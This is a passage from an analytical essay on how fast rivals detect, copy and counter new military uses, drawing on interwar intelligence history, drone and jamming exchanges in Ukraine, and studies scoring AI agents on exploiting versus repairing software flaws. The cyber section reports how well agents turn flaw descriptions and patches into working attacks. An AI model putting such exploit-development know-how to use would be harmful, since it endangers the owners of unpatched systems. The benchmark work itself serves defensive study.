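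One battleship and one fighter are too few cases to support a claim about all modern weapons, and critics have offered other explanations for the slowdown in copying. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points to export controls, intellectual property law and arms-control treaties, which also hold copiers back, and to the arms trade, which lets states buy weapons they cannot make. If legal restrictions explain much of the slowdown, how long a leader keeps its advantage depends on how well governments enforce them. But China got around many of those restrictions through theft, and its engineers still struggled.

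Some weapons are also harder to copy than others. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given in 2014 to the USCC, a US congressional commission, attributes China's progress mainly to better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, but describes missiles as a field where China's own research was already strong. Gilli and Gilli accept that some missiles are comparatively cheap and simple. Drones since 2022, many of them made from commercial parts, are even further from the difficulty of the F-22.

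Gilli and Gilli's verdict on the J-20 is now seven years old. A more recent opinion piece in The Spectator, *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, claims that China has caught up with Western technology and in places passed it. The piece relies partly on a Pakistani air force officer's account of the aircraft Pakistan says it shot down in fighting with India. Even if the claim is right, China took about two decades to catch up, which is closer to the pace Gilli and Gilli describe than to Germany's three to five years.

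Their argument covers machines, but not new ways of using them. If AI finds a better way for the American air force to fly the F-22, a rival without an equivalent aircraft cannot copy it, though it may still be able to counter it. If AI finds a better way to combine trucks, radios and cheap drones, the rival probably has all of them already, but would still have to make the organisational change that Horowitz describes. How quickly a rival can copy a new use therefore depends a good deal on whether it already has the equipment.

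### What slows detection

Stoffel reported the facts from Berlin, but his government failed to act on them. In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, studied how common such failures were. Through nine cases, he examined how American army and navy intelligence followed new weapons and methods in Japan, Germany and Britain between 1918 and 1941. Forest (2003) reviews the book and summarizes its findings in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*.

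American military intelligence had a mixed record, though a better one than earlier historians had claimed. American attachés in Germany were on good terms with German officers and learned some closely held secrets. American reports on German and British tank forces helped shape the organisation and doctrine of the United States' own. But the intelligence services understood German air doctrine poorly and did not grasp the German work on ballistic and cruise missiles. Their worst failure was on Japan, which Mahnken blames on Japanese secrecy and fixed American ideas about how the Japanese would fight.

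Pyke (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about Japanese air power. American intelligence treated Japan as its main target after 1918 but still underrated its air forces in 1941. In the last part of *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, his series for the website Balloons to Drones, he finds that American assessments of Japan's industrial weaknesses stayed accurate, but those of its technology and tactics became poor once Japan tightened its secrecy. Observers then relied on open sources and their existing beliefs, and ignored or explained away evidence of Japanese inventiveness. Secrecy alone cannot explain this, since the Zero fighter was in combat over China from September 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor.

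Mahnken attributes the misses to how intelligence services directed their attention. They watched established weapons more closely than they searched for new ones. They noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war but overlooked methods that nobody had yet tried in combat. They also recognised an innovation more easily if their own forces were exploring it than if those forces had rejected it or never considered it. By that reasoning, a rival is most likely to be surprised by uses its own officers have dismissed.

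Militaries could also observe a useful foreign design and take years to act on it. Mahnken credits reports on Japanese landings in China with influencing the design of American landing craft. In 1937 Victor Krulak, a young Marine officer, photographed Japanese boats with bow ramps at Shanghai. By his own account, the navy filed his report and forgot it. The American boat with a bow ramp appeared in 1941.

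Mahnken's evidence covers one country's underfunded intelligence services before satellites and electronic surveillance, so we cannot infer from it how often a modern service would miss a new use. But the habits he describes do not depend on how intelligence is collected. More sensors produce more reports, and someone still has to decide which ones matter.

The later *Innovating for Great Power Competition*, by Mahnken, Montgomery and Hacker, divides innovation into speculation, experimentation and implementation, which helps explain when rivals can see it happening. Officers speculate in journals, experiment in exercises with trial units, and implement by changing doctrine and formations, all of which a foreign attaché can watch for. A force that used AI to do most of its speculating and experimenting in simulation would leave fewer of these traces. Faster exploitation could then deprive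 rivals of the warning they used to get, even as AI helps them interpret the remaining evidence.

### Which of these delays could AI shorten?

The failures Mahnken describes are mostly cognitive, and they look like the easiest for AI to reduce. A rival could have a model read every intelligence report on a foreign army and list the explanations its own analysts had ruled out. Every month, it could also ask the model what an enemy might be doing with methods its own forces had rejected. Some bias would remain, because models learn largely from what people have written, and writers on war have given far more space to established weapons than to untried ones. A model's warning also would not have helped France much in the 1860s, when the government already had an accurate one from Stoffel.

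The mine shows how little of a delay can be spent on thinking. Britain understood the type of weapon within a week, but it then waited more than two months for a specimen, and after that it needed cable, generators and time in dockyards. Preparation is the only part that AI might have shortened greatly. Roskill thinks it was difficult, if not impossible, to design a sweep in advance for every firing rule an enemy might choose, and a modern AI system could perhaps have worked through many of them. But somebody would still have had to pay to build and test the sweeps. Before the war, officials cut a single ship for exploding magnetic mines from the 1939 budget as "unwarranted expenditure", though ships of this kind later proved unsuccessful.

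Shortages of reactors and uranium delayed the Soviet bomb, much as shortages of cylinders and trained men had delayed the British gas attack of 1915. AI may help engineers plan a plant or find faults in a process, but they still have to build the plant. Long building times can also hurt the country in the lead. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had made its first deployment. The scenario leaves out the time needed to build the new sensors and put them in the sea.

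Of the obstacles to copying, tacit knowledge is the one where AI's effect is hardest to judge. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that AI could complement human creativity and intuition in weapons design but not replace them. Pruet and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI models, claim that deep learning, the method behind those models, will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. The data condition matters here because much of the knowledge needed to build a jet engine comes from running engines until they break, and most of those results are unpublished. A rival with an excellent model would still need test stands and several years of failures on them, though it might need fewer failures than China did.

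AI can do least to shorten organisational delays, because the information needed is usually already available. Anyone could read how the Prussian general staff worked, but France still took until about 1890 to give its own staff a lasting chief. Pruet and colleagues interviewed security officials, who often named adoption as the decisive factor with AI too. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depended less on the technology than "on the assimilation process". This applies as much to a leader using its own discoveries as to a rival copying them.

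## How quickly are new uses answered in the war in Ukraine?

Russia and Ukraine have had strong reasons to cut the delays that held France back after 1866. They fight each other daily, and both change their equipment and tactics mid-campaign. They have answered some new uses within weeks. Other answers have taken six months to two years, mostly because they required something factories had to make in large numbers.

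### Where the six-week figure comes from

Officials and journalists often say that a new technology in Ukraine meets a countermeasure within about six weeks. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) reports six weeks as an average and credits it to a French parliamentary committee on foreign affairs and defence. The article names no cases and describes no method, so the committee may have calculated the average from dated cases of new technologies and their countermeasures, or repeated somebody's estimate.

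Nick Reynolds, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, used the same number, but for a "six week learning cycle on the battlefield". He is quoted in *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. His RUSI paper with Watling, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), draws on fieldwork in Ukraine in November 2024 and January 2025. A learning cycle could mean the time a unit needs to notice a problem, change something and try again, and an effective countermeasure may take several such cycles.

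The figure closest to a measurement is for one weapon, Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming. In May 2024 the Washington Post described Ukrainian assessments in which the shell's success rate also fell below 10 per cent, but over several months.

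Six weeks is probably a fair estimate for changes to software, radio settings and tactics. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, told The Canadian Press that drone hardware is relatively simple, but software and communications change so fast that what works today may fail in six or eight weeks. Clark and colleagues also describe flight profiles and payloads changing over weeks. Kazocins cited a Ukrainian system that detected Russian drones by sound so that heavy machine guns could shoot them down. The Russians responded by flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range, which required no new equipment.

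### Satellite guidance against jamming

In June 2022 Ukraine began firing American satellite-guided rockets from HIMARS launchers at Russian ammunition depots, headquarters and the bridges over the Dnipro near Kherson. The strikes made it very hard for Russia to supply its army across the river, and it withdrew from the west bank that November. Ukrainian ground attacks and Russia's shortage of troops also contributed. CNN reported in May 2023 that Russian jamming was making the rockets miss more often. Ukraine therefore had at least several months in which the rockets were nearly fully effective. It regained the west bank within about five months, and Russia has not retaken it. Of the exchanges described here, this one came closest to giving one side a decisive advantage, though only in one region.

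In 2023 Russia began turning old bombs into glide bombs by adding wings and satellite guidance, so that aircraft could release them from beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. The bombs wrecked fortified positions that artillery had failed to break and helped Russia take the town of Avdiivka in February 2024. By 2025, according to CSIS, Ukraine could disrupt the bombs' use of GLONASS, Russia's equivalent of GPS, and send them up to a kilometre off course.

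That answer took about two years and is only partly effective. CSIS describes the diverted bombs exploding harmlessly in open fields, but a bomb aimed at the middle of a town can miss by a kilometre and still hit the town. Russia has also fitted its bombs with antennas that filter out more of the jamming.

A jammer must be powerful enough, in the right place and tuned to the right signal. Both armies knew the principle before 2022, but they had to learn how each weapon used the signal and then build enough jammers to cover the places the enemy wanted to hit.

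### Radio control, cables and automatic guidance

Ukraine pioneered the use of first-person-view (FPV) racing drones as cheap guided weapons that dive into a target and explode. CNAS (2024) calls Russia a fast follower. Russia copied the method within months and was using it against Ukraine's counteroffensive by the summer of 2023.

Both sides then jammed the radio link between pilot and drone. The link is weakest in the final seconds, when the drone drops low and trees or buildings block the signal. One answer was to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone, which jamming does not affect. CSIS says the cable can be up to 10 kilometres long. Russia fielded these drones first, in 2024, and Ukraine copied them within about a year. Russia used them against the main supply road into the part of its Kursk region that Ukraine had occupied. Ukraine had lost most of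 that territory by the spring of 2025. North Korean troops and heavy Russian attacks also contributed, but the Ukrainian force could not stay without supplies.

Ukraine also responded with AI that lets a drone lock onto a target the operator has picked and steer itself through the last part of the flight without a link. Cable solves much the same problem, but it is a commercial product and works against any target the pilot can see, while the software has to recognise the target from a moving camera.

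Russia has kept extending the reach of its drones. The T0514 highway is a supply road 25 to 54 kilometres from the front. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, took Ukrainian warnings about the road as a sign that Russian drones could threaten traffic much farther behind the front than before. The head of the Donetsk regional administration claimed that the drones "fully control" it. Vehicles can hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front, according to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*.

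Armies have adapted by exposing fewer troops and vehicles to drones. Troops advance on foot in small groups, both sides hang nets over roads, and CSIS reports that Russian units have moved supplies by donkey and horse. These measures save lives but slow advances and supply. Small explosive drones cause around 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, according to Kyiv Independent (2026).

The six-week figure can be misleading. Each frequency, antenna or guidance method has quickly lost much of its value, but the general use of cheap drones to chase single vehicles or soldiers has survived more than three years of countermeasures. Because both sides have these drones, neither can win with them.

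### Jet-powered attack drones

The best-documented exchange concerns long-range attack drones. Russia first used the Iranian-designed Shahed in September 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran. Ukraine shot many of them down with guns, missiles and jamming, then added interceptor drones, which are small, fast craft that hunt other drones. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). By the first half of 2026, Ukraine reported stopping around 95 per cent of the propeller-driven drones.

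Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on technology, claimed on 3 June that interceptor drones alone were bringing down about half of the Shaheds, up from about 10 per cent over the winter. Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* also reports his estimate that the propeller models would stop being worth launching once interception passed 70 to 80 per cent. RBC-Ukraine had already listed evasive manoeuvres, flying very low and flying faster as ways for Russia to escape the interceptors. The experts it cited thought flying faster was the most practical.

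Russia chose to make its drones faster. The propeller-driven Geran-2 reaches about 185 km/h. The Kyiv Independent gives top speeds of 500 km/h for the jet-powered Geran-4 and 600 km/h for the Geran-5, though Ukraine's defence ministry says jet drones fly at around 400 km/h. Russia launched 180 jet drones in all of 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026). In May, Ukrainian military intelligence still regarded their use as mainly experimental, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). *A war of drones* (2026), by the Ukrainian data-journalism outlet Texty, counts about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July.

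The interception rates in the table come from Ukrainian authorities, who have an interest in showing progress, and nobody outside has checked them.

| Period (2026) | Jet drones launched | Share stopped, as Ukraine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | About 350 in June | 50–60% |
| Late September | Perhaps 3,500 in the month | 55% |
| October | Not given | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 in the week | 77.4% |

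The summer range and the October rate are from Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026), and the September rate is from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026). The September launch total is an estimate, made by dividing the number of jet drones shot down, 1,935, by Zoria's rate of 55 per cent. The number shot down is from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). The November figures are the General Staff's, from UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

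The November rate covers one week, and results still vary from night to night. The air force reported stopping 34 of 52 jet drones (65 per cent) in the night to 2 December (UNN, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 77 drones, most of them jet-powered*, 2026) and 29 of 36 (about 80 per cent) a day later (UNN, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 88 drones*, 2026). Both counts were preliminary.

On these figures, Ukraine took nearly six months from the June surge to stop three-quarters of the jet drones, about four times the six-week figure. Measured from Russia's first jet drones in 2025, Russia's advantage has lasted more than a year and has not fully ended.

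A rising interception rate also does not show how many drones got through. In May, Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones of all types. If Ukraine stopped 95 per cent of them, about 85 a week got past. In the last week of November, Russia launched just over 1,900 and Ukraine stopped nearly 1,600, so more than 300 got past. Some of these were decoys and others probably crashed or lost their way, but the number that escaped interception was nearly four times the weekly figure for May. Ukraine's countermeasure was working, but Russia was still better off than before it switched to jets.

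Russia's gains mostly affected Kyiv. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that Russia began sending small groups of jet drones every half hour or so through the day, and that the city spent a total of 15 hours under air-raid alerts on 27 August. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026) cites Texty's reconstruction of flight paths from monitoring channels, which found that drones flew more than 19,000 kilometres inside the city limits between 1 August and 20 October, compared with 4,300 in the same period of 2025. Attacks killed people, damaged railways and closed shops several times a day, but the front line barely moved.

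The new jet drones also made air defense more expensive for Ukraine. Missiles that can hit a cruise missile can hit a fast drone, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* points out, but the jet drones were too fast for cheap interceptors. Ukraine therefore had to rely again on expensive weapons, which it lacks in sufficient numbers. Jet drones also cost Russia more and are harder to build, and its monthly launches fell below 5,000 in July.

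### Production set the pace

Ukrainian engineers had developed most of a countermeasure before Russia's jet drones arrived in large numbers. In August, an engineer on one interceptor programme told the Kyiv Independent that Russia's slow introduction of the drones had given his team warning, and that the team already had prototypes fast enough to catch them. Janes, the defence publisher, reported on 8 June that two firms were testing jet-powered interceptors. The first one entered Ukrainian service on 21 August.

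By then Russia was making about 3,000 jet drones a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. At about the same time, a Ukrainian official told the Wall Street Journal that Ukraine had interceptors that could catch the newest models, but had only a few hundred and needed thousands. On 11 September, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* that the new interceptors had tested well, and that a military spokesman considered making enough of them the harder job. In October the head of Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000. Russia launched more jet drones than that in one week of November.

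Production also explains why the interception rate barely changed between June and September. Ukraine shot down perhaps 200 jet drones in June, judging by the early-summer rate, and 1,935 in September, but Russia's launches also rose about tenfold. Had launches stayed at June's level, the improvement in Ukraine's defences would have nearly ended the jet drones' advantage.

The earlier effort to counter propeller-driven drones took a similar amount of time. Brave1 opened a competition in April 2024 for interceptor drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 kilometres an hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026). Ukraine proved such interceptors in combat in 2025, and Texty dates their use at scale to 2026. About two years passed between the written requirement and interceptors stopping half of all Shaheds.

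It is hard to say exactly how much the interceptors achieved. Defence24 credits them with destroying more than 33,000 drones of various types in March 2026 alone, while Texty counts more than 3,500 destroyed by May. The larger number presumably includes small drones near the front, and the smaller one doesn't. Defence24 put the interceptors' success against jet drones in August at only about 10 per cent of launches. The General Staff attributes a significant part of the later improvement to F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Weather matters too, since most interceptor crews still need to see the target and cannot find drones that fly inside cloud.

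Texty blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jet drones. On 4 June the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Russia planned to make half of its attack drones jet-powered. As with Stoffel's reports from Berlin, leaders had some warning but gave the orders late. If factories had started on faster interceptors in the spring, when Russia was still experimenting, they might have shortened the window by months without needing any new idea.

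Russia plans to keep outproducing the defence. President Zelensky said in September that Russian internal documents showed a plan to spend about $12 billion on jet drones and other one-way attack drones in 2027. Ukraine has obvious reasons to publicise such documents, but the plan fits what Russia did over the summer. Russia has also been adding cheap cruise missiles, the Banderol and the Filin, which will need their own countermeasures.

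### Russia as a fast follower

Both armies constantly copy each other, although accounts of the war focus mostly on countermeasures. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general who visits Ukraine regularly, describes copying as a skill that Russia has practised. A fast follower lets someone else prove that an idea works, watches what goes wrong, and fields an improved version as the idea begins to spread. In war, patents no longer protect inventors, and most capital barriers to copying disappear. Ryan finds that drone innovations have often been adopted within weeks of showing their potential in use.

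Two of his examples are organisational. Russia copied Ukraine's mobile groups for shooting down drones and its Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military for drones. Ukraine set up this branch in the first half of 2024, and Russia announced an equivalent more than a year later, in November 2025. The delay is much shorter than the decades that Prussia's rivals needed to copy its general staff, but it still suggests that new organisations spread more slowly than new drones, as Horowitz's theory predicts.

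Ryan has also asked whether Russia can copy Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman in northern Donetsk region. Andrii Biletskyi, the commander of the 3rd Army Corps, claims that his troops retook 16 settlements and 277 square kilometres in four phases, and that Russia lost about 8,000 soldiers. Ryan treats the operation as proof that armies can still attack successfully on a battlefield full of drones.

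The corps prepared in secret and used deception, whereas open speculation about Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had given Russia seven months to get ready. Before Vivaldi began, the corps reorganised its command systems, struck fuel pipelines and supply depots far behind the front, and set up radio beacons on the ground so that its drones could navigate when Russia jammed GPS. Heavy bomber drones carried small ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions, where the robots destroyed Russian drones. Other robots cleared paths for the assault troops. The corps sent in armoured vehicles only after this, and in limited numbers.

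Ryan expects Russia to try to copy all this. The beacons and the ground robots look easy to copy, because Russia already builds drones and robots and can examine captured ones. Coordinating them is harder, because a Russian corps would have to make its drone crews, robot operators, artillery and infantry work to one plan, and keep that plan secret from an enemy who watches the whole front from the air. CSIS reports that Russia has standardised on a few drone models and that its Rubicon units, which specialise in drone warfare, have sped up the sharing of lessons, so Russia has some of the organisation it would need.

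A Russian version would also face the army that invented the method, and Ukraine knows which preparations give it away and which parts fail first. The British had a similar problem at Loos, where they used gas against the Germans, who had used it first. Vivaldi's methods may therefore work best for Russia in weaker sectors, where Ukraine has few drone crews.

Both sides innovate and copy each other. Ukraine copied Russia's cable drones. Ryan argues in *Adaptation War* that Ukraine often innovates faster, while Russia has learned to copy and to spread lessons through its forces and industry. A country that invents more but expands production more slowly can lose the benefit of its ideas.

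### How much of the speed comes from AI?

AI has improved several weapons in this war. Defence24 estimates that by early June 2026 Ukraine had automated about 95 per cent of the interception of a Shahed. The operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor then calculates its own path, recognises the drone and steers into it. Each pilot therefore needs less skill, which is important for an army that trains thousands of them. RBC-Ukraine reports success rates above 60 per cent for AI-guided interceptors. AI also speeds up targeting, and CSIS puts the time from detection to destruction at little more than 30 seconds in some cases.

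These are uses of AI in weapons, but none of the exchanges above depended on AI to find the new use or the countermeasure. People decided to fly higher, unroll a cable, fit a jet engine and put ground robots under bomber drones. In his account of Vivaldi, Ryan credits Ukrainian planners with the methods.

The speed seems to come from more ordinary sources than AI. Many of the parts are commercial, so a designer can buy a better camera or motor within a week. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* attributes Russia's progress with attack drones to rapid redesign, factories running competing programmes, electronics from Chinese markets and constant feedback from the battlefield. Modifications made in workshops sometimes become standard.

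Makers also hear directly from soldiers. DK Unity, a Latvian drone manufacturer, told The Canadian Press that its Ukrainian partner works with more than 100 combat units and passes on their experience every week. Ukrainian troops reprogram drones and print new parts at the front. Ukraine has also cut the time it takes to buy drones from months or years to weeks, according to CSIS. In the window model, these practices shorten detection and design, the same steps that AI is expected to shorten.

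AI software that recognises a tank or a Shahed drone needs many images of them in bad light and at odd angles. An army in daily combat collects these images as it fights, which an army at peace cannot do. Shared systems like Delta also let one unit learn from another's losses.

Russia uses AI in much the same way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), describes a cycle in which Russia takes available AI tools, tests them in combat and scales up what works. Russia doesn't need to lead in AI to do this, as long as it can get good enough models.

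Nobody has measured these causes separately, which would be hard because they arrived at nearly the same time. Their order is some evidence, though, since drone and jamming crews were already answering each other within weeks in 2023, before AI guidance was common. Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) adds that almost all the technologies in use existed before the 2022 invasion. The war sped up choosing, combining and mass-producing them. AI could speed up the choosing by searching for combinations faster, but the jet drones suggest that factory production would then limit the pace.

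### Two closely matched armies

Conditions in Ukraine favour quick answers. Two large armies have fought along the same front for years, so each sees a new use within days and can often pick up the wreckage. They started with similar Soviet equipment, their engineers were trained in similar ways, and they now buy many of the same Chinese parts. When one side finds a new use, the other usually already has the means to copy it. Answers would probably take longer in a war between less similar countries, or at the start of a war after a long peace.

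CSIS notes that the two sides in Gaza have not kept overtaking each other as Russia and Ukraine have, because Israel was far ahead in technology and Hamas lacked the skills and industry to respond. But Hamas found a way through Israel's automated border defences in October 2023, so a weak side can still counter a strong one when it has time to study a system that doesn't change.

People disagree about how far the lessons of the war apply elsewhere. The head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that they will shape fighting between more sophisticated forces too, and cites the trouble Iranian drones have given American and Gulf militaries. The Kyiv Independent reports that those drones got through American defences and did billions of dollars' worth of damage, and that Ukrainian specialists and interceptors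 then helped protect American bases. The United States had been able to watch Shahed attacks and Ukraine's countermeasures for more than three years, and had the money and engineers to copy those countermeasures, but it did not treat the task as urgent.

The front has also remained static while countermeasures have come quickly. Bolton and Nagl (2026), in *Innovation and Adaptation*, find that 2024 brought fast innovation, inconclusive counterattacks and very small territorial gains, with losses of life and equipment unseen in Europe since the Second World War. In 2026 Russia's advances largely stalled after Ukraine learned to counter its infiltration tactics, in which small groups slip between defended positions. This is what we would expect if countermeasures arrive before an army can exploit an advantage. However, minefields, shortages of men and the difficulty of moving under drones would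 produce the same result, and Kherson and Vivaldi show that a well-prepared attacker can still take ground.

The war doesn't show what would happen if one side had much better AI. Both armies use AI in their weapons, and neither has had exclusive access to a system that could produce dozens of tested uses in a month. A side with such a system would still have to build whatever the new uses required. Against an enemy with similar factories and parts, it would probably gain most from uses that need no new production, such as a different route, altitude or order of attack. But the enemy can often answer those without new production too, as drones did by climbing 400 metres.

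## In software security, does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Factory output limited the slowest exchanges in Ukraine. Software has no such limit, because a repair costs almost nothing to copy once written. Software security also offers the best measurements of what AI does for each side. Attackers and defenders can run the same models on the same program, and researchers can score or time each step, from finding a flaw to installing the repair. The results are usually clear too, since an attack on a test server either gets in or fails, while officers can argue for years about whether a tactic worked.

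A flaw that an attacker has learned to exploit is equivalent to a new operational use. The patch is the countermeasure. The time spent writing it is design time, and the time spent getting it onto everyone's machines is fielding time. But in software, defenders often find the flaw first and can have a countermeasure ready before anyone attacks, as the British did against phosgene in 1915.

### Scoring the same models on attack and repair

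*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files by themselves, on 25 real software systems. It used 40 flaws for which companies had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485. In three separate tasks, the agents had to find a flaw with no hints, write a working attack given a description of a flaw, and repair the code given the description. A repair counted only if a known attack then failed and the system still passed its tests, including checks on the server and database.

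OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, running the company's o3 model, repaired 36 of the 40 flaws and exploited 19. Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, repaired 35 and exploited 23. But the five agents the researchers built, which could only type commands into a terminal, were roughly as good at attack as at repair.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 87.5 per cent of the flaws when it ran in Claude Code, but at most 60 per cent in the researchers' own agent. Much of the defenders' advantage therefore seems to have come from tools made for editing code, and attackers could presumably build tools equally suited to their work. Finding flaws without hints was much harder, and the best agent succeeded in only 12.5 per cent of the tasks.

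Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes between AI agents on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. Two teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each ran one attacking and one defending agent, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their own machine, while the attackers started with only the address of the other team's machine. A team lost points whenever its services stopped working.

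Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases, while attackers gained access in 13, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the defenders' advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only repairs that left every service running.

| Test | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: Codex CLI with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues: Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
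| Zhang and colleagues: Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: researchers' own agents | 37.5–67.5% | 35–60% |
| Balassone and colleagues: any repair | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Balassone and colleagues: repair, services kept running | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| Balassone and colleagues: repair, services kept running, no break-in | 28.3% | 15.2% |

Of the 25 teams that repaired something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available, in some cases because the agent had broken an unrelated setting. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but the strictest measure did not count a machine as successfully defended if attackers failed because nobody found its flaw, so it probably makes defence look weaker than it was. Neither of the two lower repair rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 per cent, and 46 cases are too few to show that the sides were equal.

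The two studies reach different results on whether defenders keep their edge when systems must stay running. In *BountyBench* the coding tools kept theirs, even though every repair had to pass health checks. But they edited a copy of the code that nobody was using, and the researchers ran the checks afterwards. In the matches, the defenders had fifteen minutes to change a live machine that was under attack. Hospitals and military headquarters face conditions closer to those, so I give the matches more weight on this point, despite their small number. Some of the researchers who ran the matches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and their paper strongly recommends that defenders adopt tools of that kind.

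Both studies used models from 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes results from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The model was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, and it did best on two new academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Those tests measure how well a model develops attacks, so they cannot show whether its ability to fix vulnerabilities has kept pace. The 2026 evidence on repair comes mostly from real software projects, where many things vary at once.

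### What a repair gives away

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see which lines changed, and the change usually points to the mistake. In one *BountyBench* case, the patch adds a check that a user belongs to the organisation that owns a project before the program deletes it, which reveals that the old version let outsiders delete other people's projects. Captured German respirators helped the Allies identify chlorine in 1915, but in software, attackers can learn from the defender's own patch about a flaw that many of them did not know existed.

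Publishing a patch starts a race between attackers, who try to work out the flaw and exploit it, and owners, who have to install the patch. AI could speed up the attackers' work considerably, since that work is mostly reading code and testing ideas. The second task in *BountyBench* comes close to measuring how well AI does this work, because the agent starts with a description of the flaw. The best agent, which used a 2025 model, wrote a working attack for 27 of the 40 flaws, though the agents also received details that a real attacker might have had to work out.

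A bolder claim, that AI turned patches into attacks in 30 minutes, comes from a headline on TokenFeed, an anonymous news site. The site is summarising a security researcher's post, and a second-hand headline is not enough evidence to establish the figure.

The effect of faster copying depends on how quickly owners install patches. Suppose owners install a patch at a constant rate, so that half of all machines still lack it after 100 days. This simplifies the historical delays that Lohn and Jackson used. If attackers need 50 days to build an attack, 71 per cent of machines are still open when it is ready, and the average machine is exposed for 102 days. If AI cuts the 50 days to one, 99 per cent are open and the average exposure is 143 days. Building the attack fifty times faster therefore increases exposure by only 40 per cent, because most machines would still have been open after 50 days.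 If half of the owners installed the patch within 10 days, the average exposure would fall to about 13 days, even against an attack that was ready in one day.

The most quoted figure for how fast attackers move comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024, and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before a patch existed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the source of the 2025 estimate, concludes from it that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out.

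The series doesn't measure copying, however, because the mean combines attacks that came before a patch with attacks that came after it. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs, the mean is minus 7.5 days, even though three of the four attacks followed the patch. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits and attacks that nobody notices.

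One case from the same investigations shows the two kinds separately. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint, a server program for sharing documents, before a patch existed, and three more did so after the patches came out in late July 2025. The later groups may have learned from the patches, the earlier attacks or published analyses.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) counts the days between the publication of a serious flaw and its addition to a catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Between 2024 and 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Confirmed exploitation of newly published serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146.

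The catalogue records when the agency listed a flaw, which can be well after the first attack, so part of the fall might reflect faster listing. Rapid7 attributes the change to automation, AI and a criminal market in stolen access, but doesn't separate their effects. It also reports that attackers exploited only 0.8 per cent of disclosed flaws in 2025. All these figures come from companies that sell protection against attacks, and they describe 2025, before the 2026 models appeared.

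### Giving the defenders the better model first

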